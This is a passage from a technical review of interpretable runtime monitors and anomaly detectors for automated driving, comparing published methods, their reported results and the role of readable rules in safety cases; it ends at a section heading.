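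In 2022, Rahiminasab, who had worked on the 2020 study, and colleagues addressed the weak link between variables and features. The original design identifies the rain variable only after training, and it may be a different variable each time. The 2022 method reserves variables for each feature before training and adds two rules to the loss. The adaptation rule requires a change in rain to show up in the rain variables, and the isolation rule requires that it not show up in any others. The rules can be partly satisfied, so training can encourage separation without requiring it to be complete.

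On CARLA images, the reserved variables detected unusual rain with an AUROC of 0.98 and unfamiliar cities with 0.89. The gap is unsurprising because "city" covers buildings, road layout and much else. This version still requires someone to list the features and sort images by them, though only into groups such as "light rain, city three".

### Naming the features after training

*Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (De Santis, Leo and Brambilla, 2026) removes the need for a list of features. It uses PatchCore, a factory-inspection detector that compares each patch of an image with stored patches from normal images. The difference between a patch and its nearest normal match is a long list of numbers that people can't interpret. A sparse autoencoder breaks this difference down into 64 learned features, at most four of which are active in any patch.

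A multimodal language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then receives patches where a feature is strong and similar patches where it is absent. It describes the feature and labels it as uncertain, a distraction or a sign of a real anomaly. For example, it described one feature as "upside-down (flipped) packet label" and another as glare on a shiny surface. Labelling all 64 features costs about three dollars.

The researchers used the labels to change the detector. They set the distractions to zero, amplified the signs of real anomalies and recalculated the anomaly score.

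| Test images | Original AUROC | With edited features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 product categories | 0.872 | 0.886 |
| The same with artificial blur, noise, etc. | 0.807 | 0.821 |
| 3 further categories with real changes in light, position or background | 0.607 | 0.660 |

The gains are small, but here a readable explanation improved detection instead of reducing it. The controls suggest that the meaning of the features matters. On the 40 categories, editing randomly chosen features lowered the AUROC to 0.855, while choosing features by how well they had separated normal from faulty examples worked almost as well as using the language model's labels. But under real changes in conditions, the AUROC for that second method fell to 0.564, below that of the original detector.

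De Santis and colleagues also removed or amplified features one at a time. Changing features labelled as signs of anomalies affected the scores of faulty products more than those of normal ones. For features labelled as distractions, the effect did not differ significantly between the two groups. This tests the features' names more directly than the β-VAE experiments did, but the result holds only on average, and the researchers treat each description as a hypothesis. Their method also needs some faulty examples, and it made detection slightly worse on one of the four collections that make up the 40 categories.

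With this method, engineers could learn what a driving monitor reacts to without first labelling rain, glare or traffic. The distinction between anomalies and distractions would be harder to apply to driving. Glare doesn't affect whether a tin can is dented, but on a wet road it may cause a camera network to miss a pedestrian. Engineers would therefore have to label each feature by its effect on the driving function, which requires recordings in which the function fails. Street images also vary much more than factory images, and the method has not yet been shown to work on a moving car.

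## Fuzzy rules for when a camera system becomes unreliable

A monitor that reports rain or glare is more useful if rain or glare makes the driving function fail. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor that learned from examples under which conditions an object detector misses objects. Its inputs are eight operating conditions, such as the weather, the time of day and the brightness of the camera image, and it uses ten rules. The decision trees that learn from simulated drives have a similar purpose, but this monitor learned from real street photographs, and its rules have gradual boundaries instead of a tree's sharp cut-offs.

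### How dark is "dark"?

Engineers usually divide a condition such as light into bands. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a self-parking car. Its "very dark day" band runs from 10.8 to 107.5 lux, and "sunlight" begins above that. Scenes at 107 and 108 lux therefore fall into different bands, though a camera would hardly register the difference, while scenes at 11 and 107 lux fall into the same one.

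A fuzzy set has no such jump, because each scene belongs to it to a degree between 0 and 1. For example, membership in "dark" could be 1 up to 10 lux, fall linearly between 10 and 110 lux, and be 0 above that. A scene at 60 lux would then be dark to degree 0.5, which means that it is half dark, not that there is a 50% chance that it is dark.

Salvi and colleagues build each fuzzy set around a prototype, which is a typical combination of conditions. Membership is

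μ = 1 / (1 + d²/σ²)

where d is the distance between the measured conditions and the prototype, and σ² is the average squared distance of the set's training examples from it. Membership is 1 at the prototype, 0.5 at a distance of σ and 0.2 at twice that distance.

### From measured conditions to an alarm

Each rule has the form "if the conditions resemble this prototype, then the error score is a₀ + a₁o₁ + … + a₈o₈", where o₁ to o₈ are the measured conditions and a₀ to a₈ are weights learned in training. The target score is 1 for images in which the detector missed an object and 0 for the others. An image's conditions can resemble several prototypes at once, so systems of this kind usually average the rules' scores, weighting each by how closely the conditions match its prototype.

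This invented monitor measures only brightness and has two rules. The "night street" rule has its prototype at brightness 20, with a σ of 20, and gives the score 0.9 − 0.005 × brightness. The "day street" rule has its prototype at brightness 110, with a σ of 30, and gives the score 0.3 − 0.001 × brightness. A score above 0.5 sets off the alarm.

| | Brightness 40 | Brightness 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
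| Membership in "night street" | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Score from that rule | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Membership in "day street" | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Score from that rule | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Weighted average | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Alarm | Yes | No |

The explanation for the first alarm is that the scene mostly resembles a night street, where the detector often misses objects.

The real rules are harder to read because the distance d combines all eight conditions. One published prototype has a brightness of 111.2 and a clearness score of 0.48. Unless the program rescales such values, brightness will almost entirely determine which prototype an image resembles. The paper doesn't mention rescaling or explain how labels such as "snowy" become numbers.

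### Learning one image at a time

The rules come from an extended version of AlMMo, an existing algorithm that learns from a stream of examples. For each labelled image, the program does the following:

1. It predicts from the conditions whether the detector missed an object, compares this with what happened and updates a running accuracy figure.
2. If the conditions belong to an existing set, it adjusts that set's prototype, spread and weights. Otherwise, it creates a new set with this image as the prototype.
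3. It merges or deletes sets that contribute little to the predictions.

Once the accuracy is acceptable, the program saves the rules for a person to review. Engineers can also supply their own prototypes at the start.

The program needs only the detector's outputs, so it can keep learning after engineers retrain the detector. That should help with outdated monitors. However, the sets would still contain mistakes that only the old version made, so starting over may be safer after a large update.

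### The rules for a real detector

Salvi and colleagues tested the method on YOLOv5, a publicly available object detector, with photographs from the BDD100k driving dataset. They used 6,127 images to learn the rules and 2,626 to test them. The program found ten sets of conditions and rated the detector as reliable in eight. It rated the detector as unreliable in the other two, a clear night and an overcast day, both on city streets.

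The researchers turned these results into an operational design domain in the ISO 34503 standard format. It permits clear, partly cloudy, overcast and snowy weather on city streets and highways at any time of day, with one exception for each unreliable set. About 87% of the test images fell within this domain.

The specification is short enough for an engineer to check line by line, and some lines look wrong. Rain is missing from the permitted weather although neither unreliable set is rainy, presumably because no prototype was rainy. Taken literally, the exception for clear nights excludes almost nothing, because it lists a brightness of exactly 18.167, a contrast of 2.18 and a clearness of 0.12, and hardly any image will have exactly these values. The researchers copied only the prototype into the specification, which removed the gradual boundary. They acknowledge that a single prototype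 may represent its set poorly.

The paper also gives an example training image with the same three values, to within rounding, but labels it a daytime highway. One of the two descriptions is probably a mistake.

### Few false alarms and few detections

Salvi and colleagues compared their fuzzy monitor with three other classifiers and one that guesses, using two tests. The other classifiers include Gaussian naive Bayes, which is a simple statistical classifier, and a decision tree, which is a readable model like the fuzzy monitor. The first test counts every image with a missed object, while the second counts only hazardous misses, which could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead.

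| Monitor | Misses flagged | False alarm rate | Hazardous misses flagged | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 51% | 49% | 4 of 10 | 50% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 39% | 40% | 5 of 13 | 39% |
| Decision tree | 47% | 45% | 3 of 13 | 46% |
| Neural network | 7% | 9% | 11 of 13 | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 4% | 3% | 0 of 13 | 4% |

The figures above are calculated from the shares of images that the paper reports. The false alarm rates assume that every monitor ran on the same 2,291 images inside the operating domain, but that the researchers divided three of the five sets of results by all 2,626 images. Under this assumption, the shares correspond to whole numbers of images, and the random monitor's false alarm rate is near 50%, as it should be. The detection rates don't depend on the assumption.

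In the first test, the fuzzy monitor raised only 38 false alarms, against 542 for the decision tree. But it was also much worse at detection, flagging only 46 of the 1,088 images with missed objects. Both results are mainly due to how rarely it raises an alarm.

None of the monitors did much better than guessing, since each flagged good images about as often as bad ones. Of the fuzzy monitor's 84 alarms, 55% were correct, compared with about 47% if it had picked images at random. With so few alarms, that difference may be due to chance. The neural network made 11 hazardous detections, but it flagged 77% of all images in that test, and random flagging at the same rate would catch about ten.

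The fuzzy monitor had the lowest safety gain in both tests, although the paper's abstract says it increased safety more than the other monitors. Salvi and colleagues argue that the operating domain had already excluded the unreliable conditions, so the monitor had little room to improve safety. That explanation doesn't fit the first test, in which 47% of the images inside the domain still contained a missed object. It is more plausible for the second test, which had only 13 hazardous images. A monitor that flagged 4% of images at random would miss all 13 about six times in ten.

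The most likely reason for the weak results is that these eight conditions contain too little information. Whether a detector misses a car probably depends more on how large, distant or hidden the car is than on whether the sky is overcast. Other fuzzy monitors use inputs more directly related to the objects on the road. *FuzzRisk* (2025), for example, compares the output of a car's 3D object detector with objects taken from a depth map and uses fuzzy rules to turn the disagreement into a collision risk level.

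### Building the rules into a safety case

A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, starts with a broad claim, such as "the car will not hit stopped vehicles more often than the agreed limit". Engineers divide this claim into narrower ones until they can support each with a test result, a calculation or a stated assumption. A reviewer can then challenge any step.

Safety cases now matter for selling driverless cars. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as taking a safety-case approach. Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and must monitor its performance after release, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*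 (2026). The requirements listed there don't include a readable monitor, but the rules of such a monitor could serve as evidence in a safety case.

For a camera system, the difficult step is using the share of objects the detector misses to estimate how often the car will crash. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) provides a template for this step. It separates how often the detector makes each pattern of mistakes from whether that pattern is dangerous, which depends on how the car moves.

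Salvi and colleagues fill in the template for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. They leave out the two unreliable sets of conditions and multiply three numbers:

- **Hazardous misses:** the detector makes one in 23.2% of frames, calculated from the eight remaining sets and how common each one is.
- **Stopped cars:** at 40 km/h and ten frames a second, the car moves 1.1 m per frame. With a stopped car every 500 m, that is 0.0022 encounters per frame.
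- **Crashes:** every hazardous miss leads to one, which is a deliberately cautious assumption.

The result is an estimated 0.00051 crashes per frame, or about 18 crashes an hour at 10 frames per second. Stating the rate per frame makes it hard to see how high it is. The paper leaves it to a safety expert to compare the result with an acceptable limit.

Much of that comes from the third assumption. In the paper's own scenario, the car's tracking software drops an object only after nine missed frames in a row, and a crash takes five more missed frames. If misses were independent, the chance of 14 in a row would be about one in 770 million, but they aren't, because a dark car that the detector misses in one frame will look much the same in the next. The true crash rate lies between these extremes, and measuring it would require video, whereas the test used separate photographs.

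The 23.2% is also hard to reconcile with the comparison of monitors, where only 13 of 2,291 images (0.6%) had a hazardous miss. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Even a rate of 0.6% would give about one crash every two hours under the same assumptions. The example therefore shows how to connect fuzzy rules to a claim about crashes, but it doesn't show that this car would be safe.

### What a reviewer can learn from readable rules

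Readable rules help reviewers find mistakes. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use a decision tree to refine the operating limits of their parking system from simulated drives, and print the resulting rules. One rule puts the car outside its operating domain above 43.79 km/h when the sun is above a certain angle. Another puts it inside the domain above 56.64 km/h when the sun is above the same angle and there is not too much rain. At 60 km/h in dry weather with the sun that high, the rules contradict each other. Perhaps the researchers left out an upper limit of 56.64 km/h when they copied the first rule from the tree.

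Another pair of rules permits driving in heavy rain if visibility is at most 2,615 m but forbids it if visibility is better. A reviewer who knows nothing about neural networks can see that this is probably an accident of the simulated data. *AI for Safety* (2023) systematically traces such findings to a poor choice of inputs, gaps in the data or a fault in the model.

Reviewers can check all of a system's rules and find them sensible without showing that the system is safe, because the rules may leave out most of the failures. The detector may perform poorly on clear nights and overcast days, as the fuzzy monitor's rules state, yet the monitor failed to flag 1,042 of the 1,088 images with missed objects. Reviewers couldn't have discovered this by reading the rules, which don't include causes that nobody measured, such as a dirty lens.

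The safety case has the same gap. It explicitly claims that the analysis covers every hazardous pattern of mistakes in the scenario, and Salvi and colleagues assume this for their evaluation. Writing the assumption down at least lets a reviewer ask for evidence, but that evidence can't come from the rules themselves. Engineers could measure the miss rate on new recordings made within the permitted conditions and investigate the misses that no rule explains.

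People had labelled the weather and type of road in the photographs, but in a moving car the monitor would also need sensors or another learned function to supply them. If that function mistakes snow for clear weather, the monitor will apply the wrong rule and give a convincing explanation for it.

A written safety case normally stays the same when a car drives from bright sunshine into fog. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance want to update the confidence in its safety argument during the drive. They start from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, and trace its possible causes back to measurable conditions. A Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, combines these conditions with uncertainty about the model and its training data. It calculates how likely the detector is to work correctly in the current conditions and how uncertain that estimate is.

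### Deriving operating conditions from data

Other researchers derive the operating domain from recordings without using the network's mistakes. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded situation as an anchor. An anchor gives every new situation a similarity between 0 and 1, which falls with distance. The program combines these similarities s into

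total = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ)

With similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 and no other anchors nearby, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The new situation counts as inside the domain if the total reaches a threshold. Engineers choose what share of valid situations they will accept excluding, say 10%, and the program sets the threshold from recordings it held back. If the engineers know of situations outside the domain, the program narrows the influence of nearby anchors until the total for each of those situations is low enough.

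Christensen and colleagues tested this on systems that help aircraft avoid collisions. In one test, they excluded a region from the domain and measured how often each method wrongly accepted points from that region. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data, accepted 55% of them. The new method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when given examples from the excluded region.

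In the main test, over 99% of the situations that the method accepted belonged to the known domain. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of valid recordings, it recognised only 59% of the domain's test situations for vertical manoeuvres and 46% for horizontal ones. The recordings did not cover large parts of the domain, so the method had no anchors there. A monitor with this threshold would also be impractical in a car, since it would reject about one in ten ordinary situations.

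Christensen and colleagues point out that the result describes where recordings are dense, not where the system is safe. If a car has often driven past schools in low sun, that situation will be inside the domain even if its camera network misses children there. Salvi and colleagues' approach addresses this by learning from the network's mistakes. Their ten prototypes are also easier to review than the 622,110 anchors for vertical manoeuvres.

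Salvi, Weiß and Trapp (2024), from the same group, had already used fuzzy rules to find the conditions in which a lane-change assistant meets its requirements, including after its release to customers. They report a 55% improvement in what they call scalability, which allowed the assistant to operate in a broader domain.

### Supervision and explanation in SAFEXPLAIN

SAFEXPLAIN, an EU project that ended in 2025, worked on fitting deep learning into the safety processes of the car, rail and space industries. Its six partners combined a learned component with separate programs that supervise it. *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, on the European Commission's research database CORDIS, lists three checks on a prediction. They look for out-of-distribution inputs, familiar inputs on which the model still can't be trusted, and inputs with too little information, such as an image of two overlapping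 objects.

The project also distinguishes three levels of responsibility for the learned component, which may only supply extra safety-related information, intervene in managing safety, or perform the safety function itself. In the project's 2025 demonstration, described in insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025), the learned component influences decisions but does not determine them alone.

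In the car version, a learned perception program finds lanes and objects. A supervision program monitors the quality of its output and checks for anomalies, while a third program uses written rules to determine when to brake or warn of a collision. A display shows the detections, the warnings and the state of the system, according to SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025). An engineer can therefore see when the supervisor has found a problem and which rule made the car brake. This helps with debugging, but a warning about poor perception does not by itself identify the cause, which Salvi and colleagues' rules are meant to identify.

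This version runs in the CARLA simulator. For the space version, project partner AIKO simulated an approach to a satellite and added sensor noise, delayed images and deliberate changes to the model. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* reports that the diagnostics detected every fault the team introduced. It gives neither the number of faults nor a false alarm rate, and a team can prepare more easily for faults it plans than for those it hasn't thought of.

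There appears to be no published evidence that any production car uses an interpretable monitor for a learned driving function. Some may use one, since manufacturers reveal little about their monitors. The nearest published case is CW-Net, the planner that acts through named concepts, which Motional tried in a test car on roads around Las Vegas.

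## What detection loses when a monitor uses only readable signals

The fuzzy monitor used eight readable conditions and missed nearly all of the object detector's failures. That result alone doesn't show how much the restriction to readable conditions hurt detection, because a monitor with access to the whole image might have missed those failures too. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer test, which runs the same detectors on readable signals and on features that a neural network learned from the same recordings.

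### Errors in the list of tracked objects

An automated car keeps a list of the road users around it, with the position, speed and heading of each over time. The planner relies on this list, so an error in it can lead to a wrong manoeuvre. The monitor examines one object at a time and flags any whose record is unlike those in the training data. It doesn't intervene in the driving, and the manufacturer analyses the flagged objects later.

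The recordings come from nuScenes, which contains 1,000 street scenes of 20 seconds each, with two measurements a second. An existing program found and tracked the objects in the laser data. Fertig and colleagues kept objects with at least eight time steps, which left 18,253 for training and 3,841 for testing.

An engineer can plot and understand these records directly. The learned alternative converts them into an embedding, a list of numbers without individual meanings. The training method is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an approach that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022:

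1. The program blanks out four time steps of an object's record.
2. A neural network, the encoder, turns each time step of the incomplete record into 32 numbers.
3. A smaller network uses these to predict the embeddings of the four missing steps.
4. A copy of the encoder receives the complete record and computes the embeddings that the smaller network should have predicted.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the smaller network to reduce the difference.

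The copy's weights are a running average of the encoder's, which helps prevent the network from giving every object the same embedding. The network needs no labels, and unlike an autoencoder, it doesn't have to reconstruct speeds and positions, so it can ignore details that are impossible to predict.

After training, the program keeps the highest value each of the 32 numbers reaches over time. One of three standard detectors then compares the result with the training objects. The local outlier factor (LOF) checks whether an object lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours do. Angle-based outlier detection (ABOD) checks whether the other objects all lie in similar directions from it, as they do when it is far away from them. A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) describes normal objects as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds and flags objects that are improbable under all of them.

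No public driving dataset has labelled errors of this kind, so Fertig and colleagues made their own. They copied the test objects and added about 5 m/s to each copy's speed at a single time step, so half of the final test set was anomalous.

| Detector | Input | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LOF | Original data | 0.521 | 1.0% | 5.1% |
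| ABOD | Original data | 0.594 | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| GMM | Original data | 0.698 | 14.8% | 28.5% |
| LOF | Embeddings | 0.861 | 27.1% | 53.9% |
| ABOD | Embeddings | 0.877 | 23.4% | 52.9% |
| GMM | Embeddings | 0.791 | 11.4% | 38.8% |

Using the embeddings instead of the original data raises the best AUROC from 0.698 to 0.877 and nearly doubles the share of errors caught at 5% false alarms. At 1% false alarms, however, the GMM catches more errors on the original data than on the embeddings. LOF and ABOD do no better than random flagging on the original data at either false-alarm rate.

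Fertig and colleagues conclude that the monitor keeps working within a strict false alarm budget, but that depends on how strict the budget is. If the test objects come from the usual 150 nuScenes test scenes, which cover 50 minutes of driving, a false alarm rate of 1% means 38 false alarms, or about 46 an hour. Errors would also be much rarer in real driving than in the test. If one object in 1,000 had such an error, LOF on the embeddings would raise about 37 false alarms for each correct one.

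### The missing baseline

The gap in AUROC is not a good estimate of how much detection a readable monitor loses, because the test compares two kinds of input to opaque detectors. None of the six combinations is a readable monitor, even when the input is the original, readable signals. An engineer can't follow a score that depends on the angles between thousands of points in a space with dozens of dimensions.

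The format of the original data may also have put them at a disadvantage. If two cars drive in exactly the same way but 30 m apart, their positions over eight time steps contribute 8 × 30² = 7,200 to the squared distance between their records, while a single error of 5 m/s contributes 25. The error would therefore have little effect on a detector that compares distances. Rescaling the attributes would help, but the error would still affect only one of at least 32 numbers. Fertig and colleagues write only that they converted the data into a suitable format.

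The encoder, by contrast, is trained to predict a missing time step from the others, so it is well suited to detecting a step that doesn't fit. An engineer can apply the same idea with a one-line rule that flags an object if its speed differs by more than 3 m/s from the average of the speeds just before and after. The artificial error creates a difference of about 5 m/s. Steady braking creates none, because the middle speed is halfway between its neighbours. A car that suddenly brakes at 8 m/s², with successive speeds of 20, 20 and 16 m/s, creates a difference of only 2 m/s.

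A second rule could compare the speed with the distance travelled. The artificial error leaves the positions unchanged, so an object with a reported speed of 15 m/s might have moved only 5 m in half a second. Both rules would give the engineer an exact reason for the alarm. The embedding monitor gives only a score, and because it keeps just the highest values over time, it doesn't show when the error occurred.

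These rules might do worse than the embeddings if the tracking program's speed estimates are often erratic. Without a comparison of the two, the increase from 0.698 to 0.877 shows that a good representation is better than a poor one, but it is little evidence about readable monitors.

The case for learned features is stronger when each signal looks normal but the relationship between them breaks down. In *Surprised by Attention*, Özer, Ebeling and Enzweiler (2026) give the example of a plausible steering command that no longer matches the car's sideways acceleration. They warn that an autoencoder or similar model can miss this if it is flexible enough to reconstruct the signals anyway. Engineers can write a readable rule for steering because they know the physics, but they can't write rules for relationships they haven't thought of.

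### Simple detectors on a car's own signals

A car's computer also limits how complex a monitor can be. The same three researchers, two of them at Mercedes-Benz, tested ten detectors under such limits in *ECoLAD* (2026). Five were neural networks and five were older, "classical" methods. The researchers reduced computing power in stages, from full power to a single processor thread. At each stage they also shrank the detectors by fixed rules, to prevent selective retuning. In the last stage, the neural networks were half their original width, and the classical methods' work settings, such as the number of trees or histogram bins, were a quarter of their original values.

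The car data are a single recording with 80,000 time steps and 19 signals from the engine, chassis and motion sensors. About 2.2% of the test data are anomalous. The researchers also used recordings from 22 computer servers. They measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing would score an area equal to the share of anomalies, which is 0.022 for the car.

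| Detector | Type | Car, full power | Car, one thread | Servers, full power | Car windows per second, one thread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HBOS | Classical | 0.064 | 0.055 | 0.303 | 2,058,696 |
| PCA | Classical | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.448 | 7,516 |
| TimesNet | Neural network | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.280 | 1,751 |
| USAD | Neural network | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.469 | 85,785 |
| OmniAnomaly | Neural network | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.504 | 19,148 |

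The histogram-based outlier score (HBOS) had the best result of all ten on the car data, and it is also among the easiest to read. It counts how often each signal takes each range of values in normal driving, and adds up

score = −ln p₁ − ln p₂ − … − ln pₙ

where p₁ is the share of normal moments in which the first signal falls in its current range. A speed that occurs 20% of the time adds 1.6, and one that occurs 0.1% of the time adds 6.9. The terms show exactly how much each signal contributed, with none of the mixing that affects an autoencoder's errors. The price is that HBOS can't detect a broken relationship between signals, such as the one between steering and sideways acceleration, because it scores each signal separately.

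A readable detector did best here, but every detector did poorly. The top score, 0.064, is only about three times what guessing would achieve, and it comes from one recording. On the servers, HBOS was far behind OmniAnomaly.

The speed results favour simple detectors less clearly than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers use 500 windows per second as a reference point, and all ten detectors exceeded it on a single thread when only scoring time was counted. With training time included, OmniAnomaly dropped to 347 on the car data, but a car can use a model trained beforehand. Two of the three slowest detectors were classical. Speed would matter more on a real control unit, since the tests ran on a fast laptop. On a processor four times slower, TimesNet would fall below 500 windows per second, while HBOS would still exceed that rate by a factor of a thousand.

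### Detectors written by a language model

Readable detectors may do worse in comparisons because people have put less effort into designing them. Berghaus (2026), in *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector*, gave the design work to a language model, Claude Opus 4.8. The model starts with a simple program that flags extreme values, then changes it, runs it, reads the score and tries again, about 100 times in an hour. It is instructed to write a short program built on a single principle.

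Berghaus inserts artificial anomalies, such as a frozen sensor or a cycle of the wrong length, into part of the normal training data and scores each program in the search by how well it finds them. The search uses no real anomalies. A program that reacted only to extreme values would do badly, because many of the artificial anomalies stay within the normal range.

The search produced one detector for single signals and one for several signals at once. The first works as follows:

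1. It cuts the signal into short windows and calculates how much of each window's energy lies in slow and fast rhythms.
2. It describes each window by 19 numbers, such as how strongly one rhythm dominates and whether part of the window has gone quiet.
3. It measures how far these numbers lie from those of normal windows, taking into account how the numbers usually vary together.
4. It repeats this for several window lengths and combines the results.

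Berghaus tested both detectors on 16 groups of datasets, none of them from cars. The accuracy measure, which has a maximum of 100, resembles the area under the precision–recall curve but tolerates small timing errors. On the 11 groups with single signals, the new detector averaged 53.9 and the best neural network, Time-RCD, averaged 50.6. On the five groups with several signals, the new detector averaged 35.2 and the best neural network, OmniAnomaly, averaged 31.7. The new detectors came first in nine of the 16 groups but were far behind in some. On SWaT, for example, the new detector scored 30.1 and a neural network scored 47.4.

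The new detector took 0.054 seconds on one processor core to process a recording with several signals, while Time-RCD took 1.9 seconds on a graphics processor. On a second benchmark, the new detector for single signals shared the top places with k-means, a classical method.

The results are good evidence that a short program can compete with neural networks at detection, but they provide less evidence about how well it explains its alarms. An engineer can read the program and understand what it measures, but the third step combines the 19 numbers using 19 averages and 190 variances and covariances for each window length. An alarm means that the window's rhythms are unusual in combination, and the program doesn't single out a reason. Berghaus doesn't test whether people understand the alarms.

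The prompt also didn't guarantee a readable program. Given the same instructions, a different search method with another language model returned a long weighted mixture of standard detectors. Berghaus suspects this happened because this method often has the model merge ideas from different programs.

### The dispute over accuracy

Many researchers expect simpler models to be easier to read but less accurate. Cynthia Rudin, the best-known critic of this view, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that designers should build readable models from the start, and that explaining opaque models afterwards perpetuates bad practice. She holds that readable models often need not be less accurate on structured data, in which each attribute has a meaning, such as speed or distance.

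The evidence for a trade-off comes mainly from direct comparisons using the same inputs. The lane-change detector with three autoencoders made about fifteen times as many errors as a convolutional network. In *XNNTab* (2025), a comparison on seven structured datasets, the loss varied widely. On one dataset, a decision tree had an F1 score of 0.787, compared with 0.815 for XGBoost, an opaque combination of many trees. On another, the decision tree scored 0.448 and XGBoost 0.638. Logistic regression, which is even simpler, scored 0.358 on a third dataset where XGBoost scored 0.974.

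Such comparisons show that particular readable models performed worse, but a better one may exist. Rudin's side relies on finding it. Each success proves that a readable model can do that task without losing performance, but doesn't guarantee the same for the next task. The search can also be slow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) evaluated 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that models designed to have as few parts as possible took significantly longer to train. Berghaus's method could reduce the human labour, since each search took an hour and fitted within a $20 monthly subscription.

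The two sides may also mean different things by "readable". *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports almost no loss of accuracy on 55 datasets. Its readable versions averaged between 82.79% and 82.88%, and the matching opaque network averaged 82.91%. The readable versions predict by weighting known examples, so a user can look up which examples counted most. But a neural network computes the similarities behind those weights, and how it does so is as hidden as how the lane-change detector produces its reconstruction errors.

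Naming the attributes behind an alarm seems to cost little. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, train a neural network on normal data to output the negative of its input. The anomaly score is the length of

f(x) + x

where f(x) is the network's output. The sum is close to zero for normal inputs, and each of its entries belongs to one attribute, so the largest entry indicates the attribute that contributed most. The detector ranked first among 45 methods on 47 datasets. It is a neural network all the same, and can't explain why an entry is large.

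Images are harder because a pixel has no meaning by itself. A sparse autoencoder can give an image detector features that people can name, as in the factory-inspection study. But if those features reproduce only part of what the detector uses, explanations based on them will leave out the rest.

For driving, this suggests that making monitors readable should reduce detection least when they check object lists and vehicle signals, and most when they check camera images. But a monitor that relies on the object list can't detect a pedestrian who is missing from it.

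### Did the named signal cause the anomaly?

A readable explanation can be wrong, so a comparison of detectors needs to cover whether their explanations are correct as well as how many anomalies they catch. Surrogate fidelity can't replace that check, because it doesn't show whether an explanation identifies what went wrong on the road.

Many detectors report the signal with the largest error as the cause of an anomaly. *TeVAE* (2024) describes this approach, in which the root cause is taken to be the highest-scoring signal at the first moment above the threshold. Lambert (2025), in *Improving Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, distinguishes two things this approach conflates: which variables influenced the detector, and what caused the fault, which may have happened before the flagged period. For example, a worn wheel bearing might first show up as unusual steering corrections. An explanation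 that names the steering would correctly identify what influenced the detector but miss the worn bearing.

To test explanations of causes, researchers need faults whose origin they know. Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, created such faults in a cloud storage system by disconnecting disks, cutting off servers and stopping programs. The benchmark has 215 recordings, each about 18 hours long, with 171 signals measured once a minute. For every fault, it lists the signals from the components the team tampered with.

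Stanzione and colleagues tested 18 detectors, then took three of the best and ranked the signals by their contribution to each anomaly score. They graded the rankings by normalised discounted cumulative gain, in which each affected signal adds 1 / log₂(rank + 1) points and the total is divided by the best possible total. If only one signal is affected, a detector scores 1 for ranking it first, 0.5 for ranking it third and 0.33 for ranking it seventh.

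All three detectors performed strongly at detection but ranked the signals barely better than chance. They did worst on disk failures, which affected 4 to 12 signals on average. They did best on failures that affected about 140 of the 171 signals, but in those cases a random choice would be right four times in five.

The team also asked five language models to identify one affected signal from charts, descriptions or summary statistics. On average they were right in 1% to 2% of cases, and most reported an anomaly in almost every recording, including the normal ones. Telling the models whether there was an anomaly raised their accuracy at naming a signal by about 7 percentage points.

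A lane-change monitor with six signals has a much easier task than a detector with 171, so these results may exaggerate the problem for cars. But they show that good detection is no evidence of a good explanation. The same mistake could happen in a car. In the steering attacks on REXAD, for example, the distance to the roadside also had a high error.

*Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) reports a better result on an easier task. Its image detector classifies each anomaly as logical, such as a wrong number of parts, or structural, such as visible damage, and was correct for 73.8% of them. Guessing would be right about half the time. The figure measures whether the explanations are correct, although the paper presents it as evidence that they are faithful to the detector. An explanation that faithfully reflects a detector's mistake would be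 wrong about the anomaly.

Engineers could run a similar test on a driving monitor by altering one signal at a time and counting how often the explanation includes the altered signal. Fertig and colleagues' artificial speed errors would suit this test. It should also include real but unusual driving, because an error in the tracker's speed measurement needs a different fix from an unusual speed the car actually reached.

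### Stable explanations and better decisions

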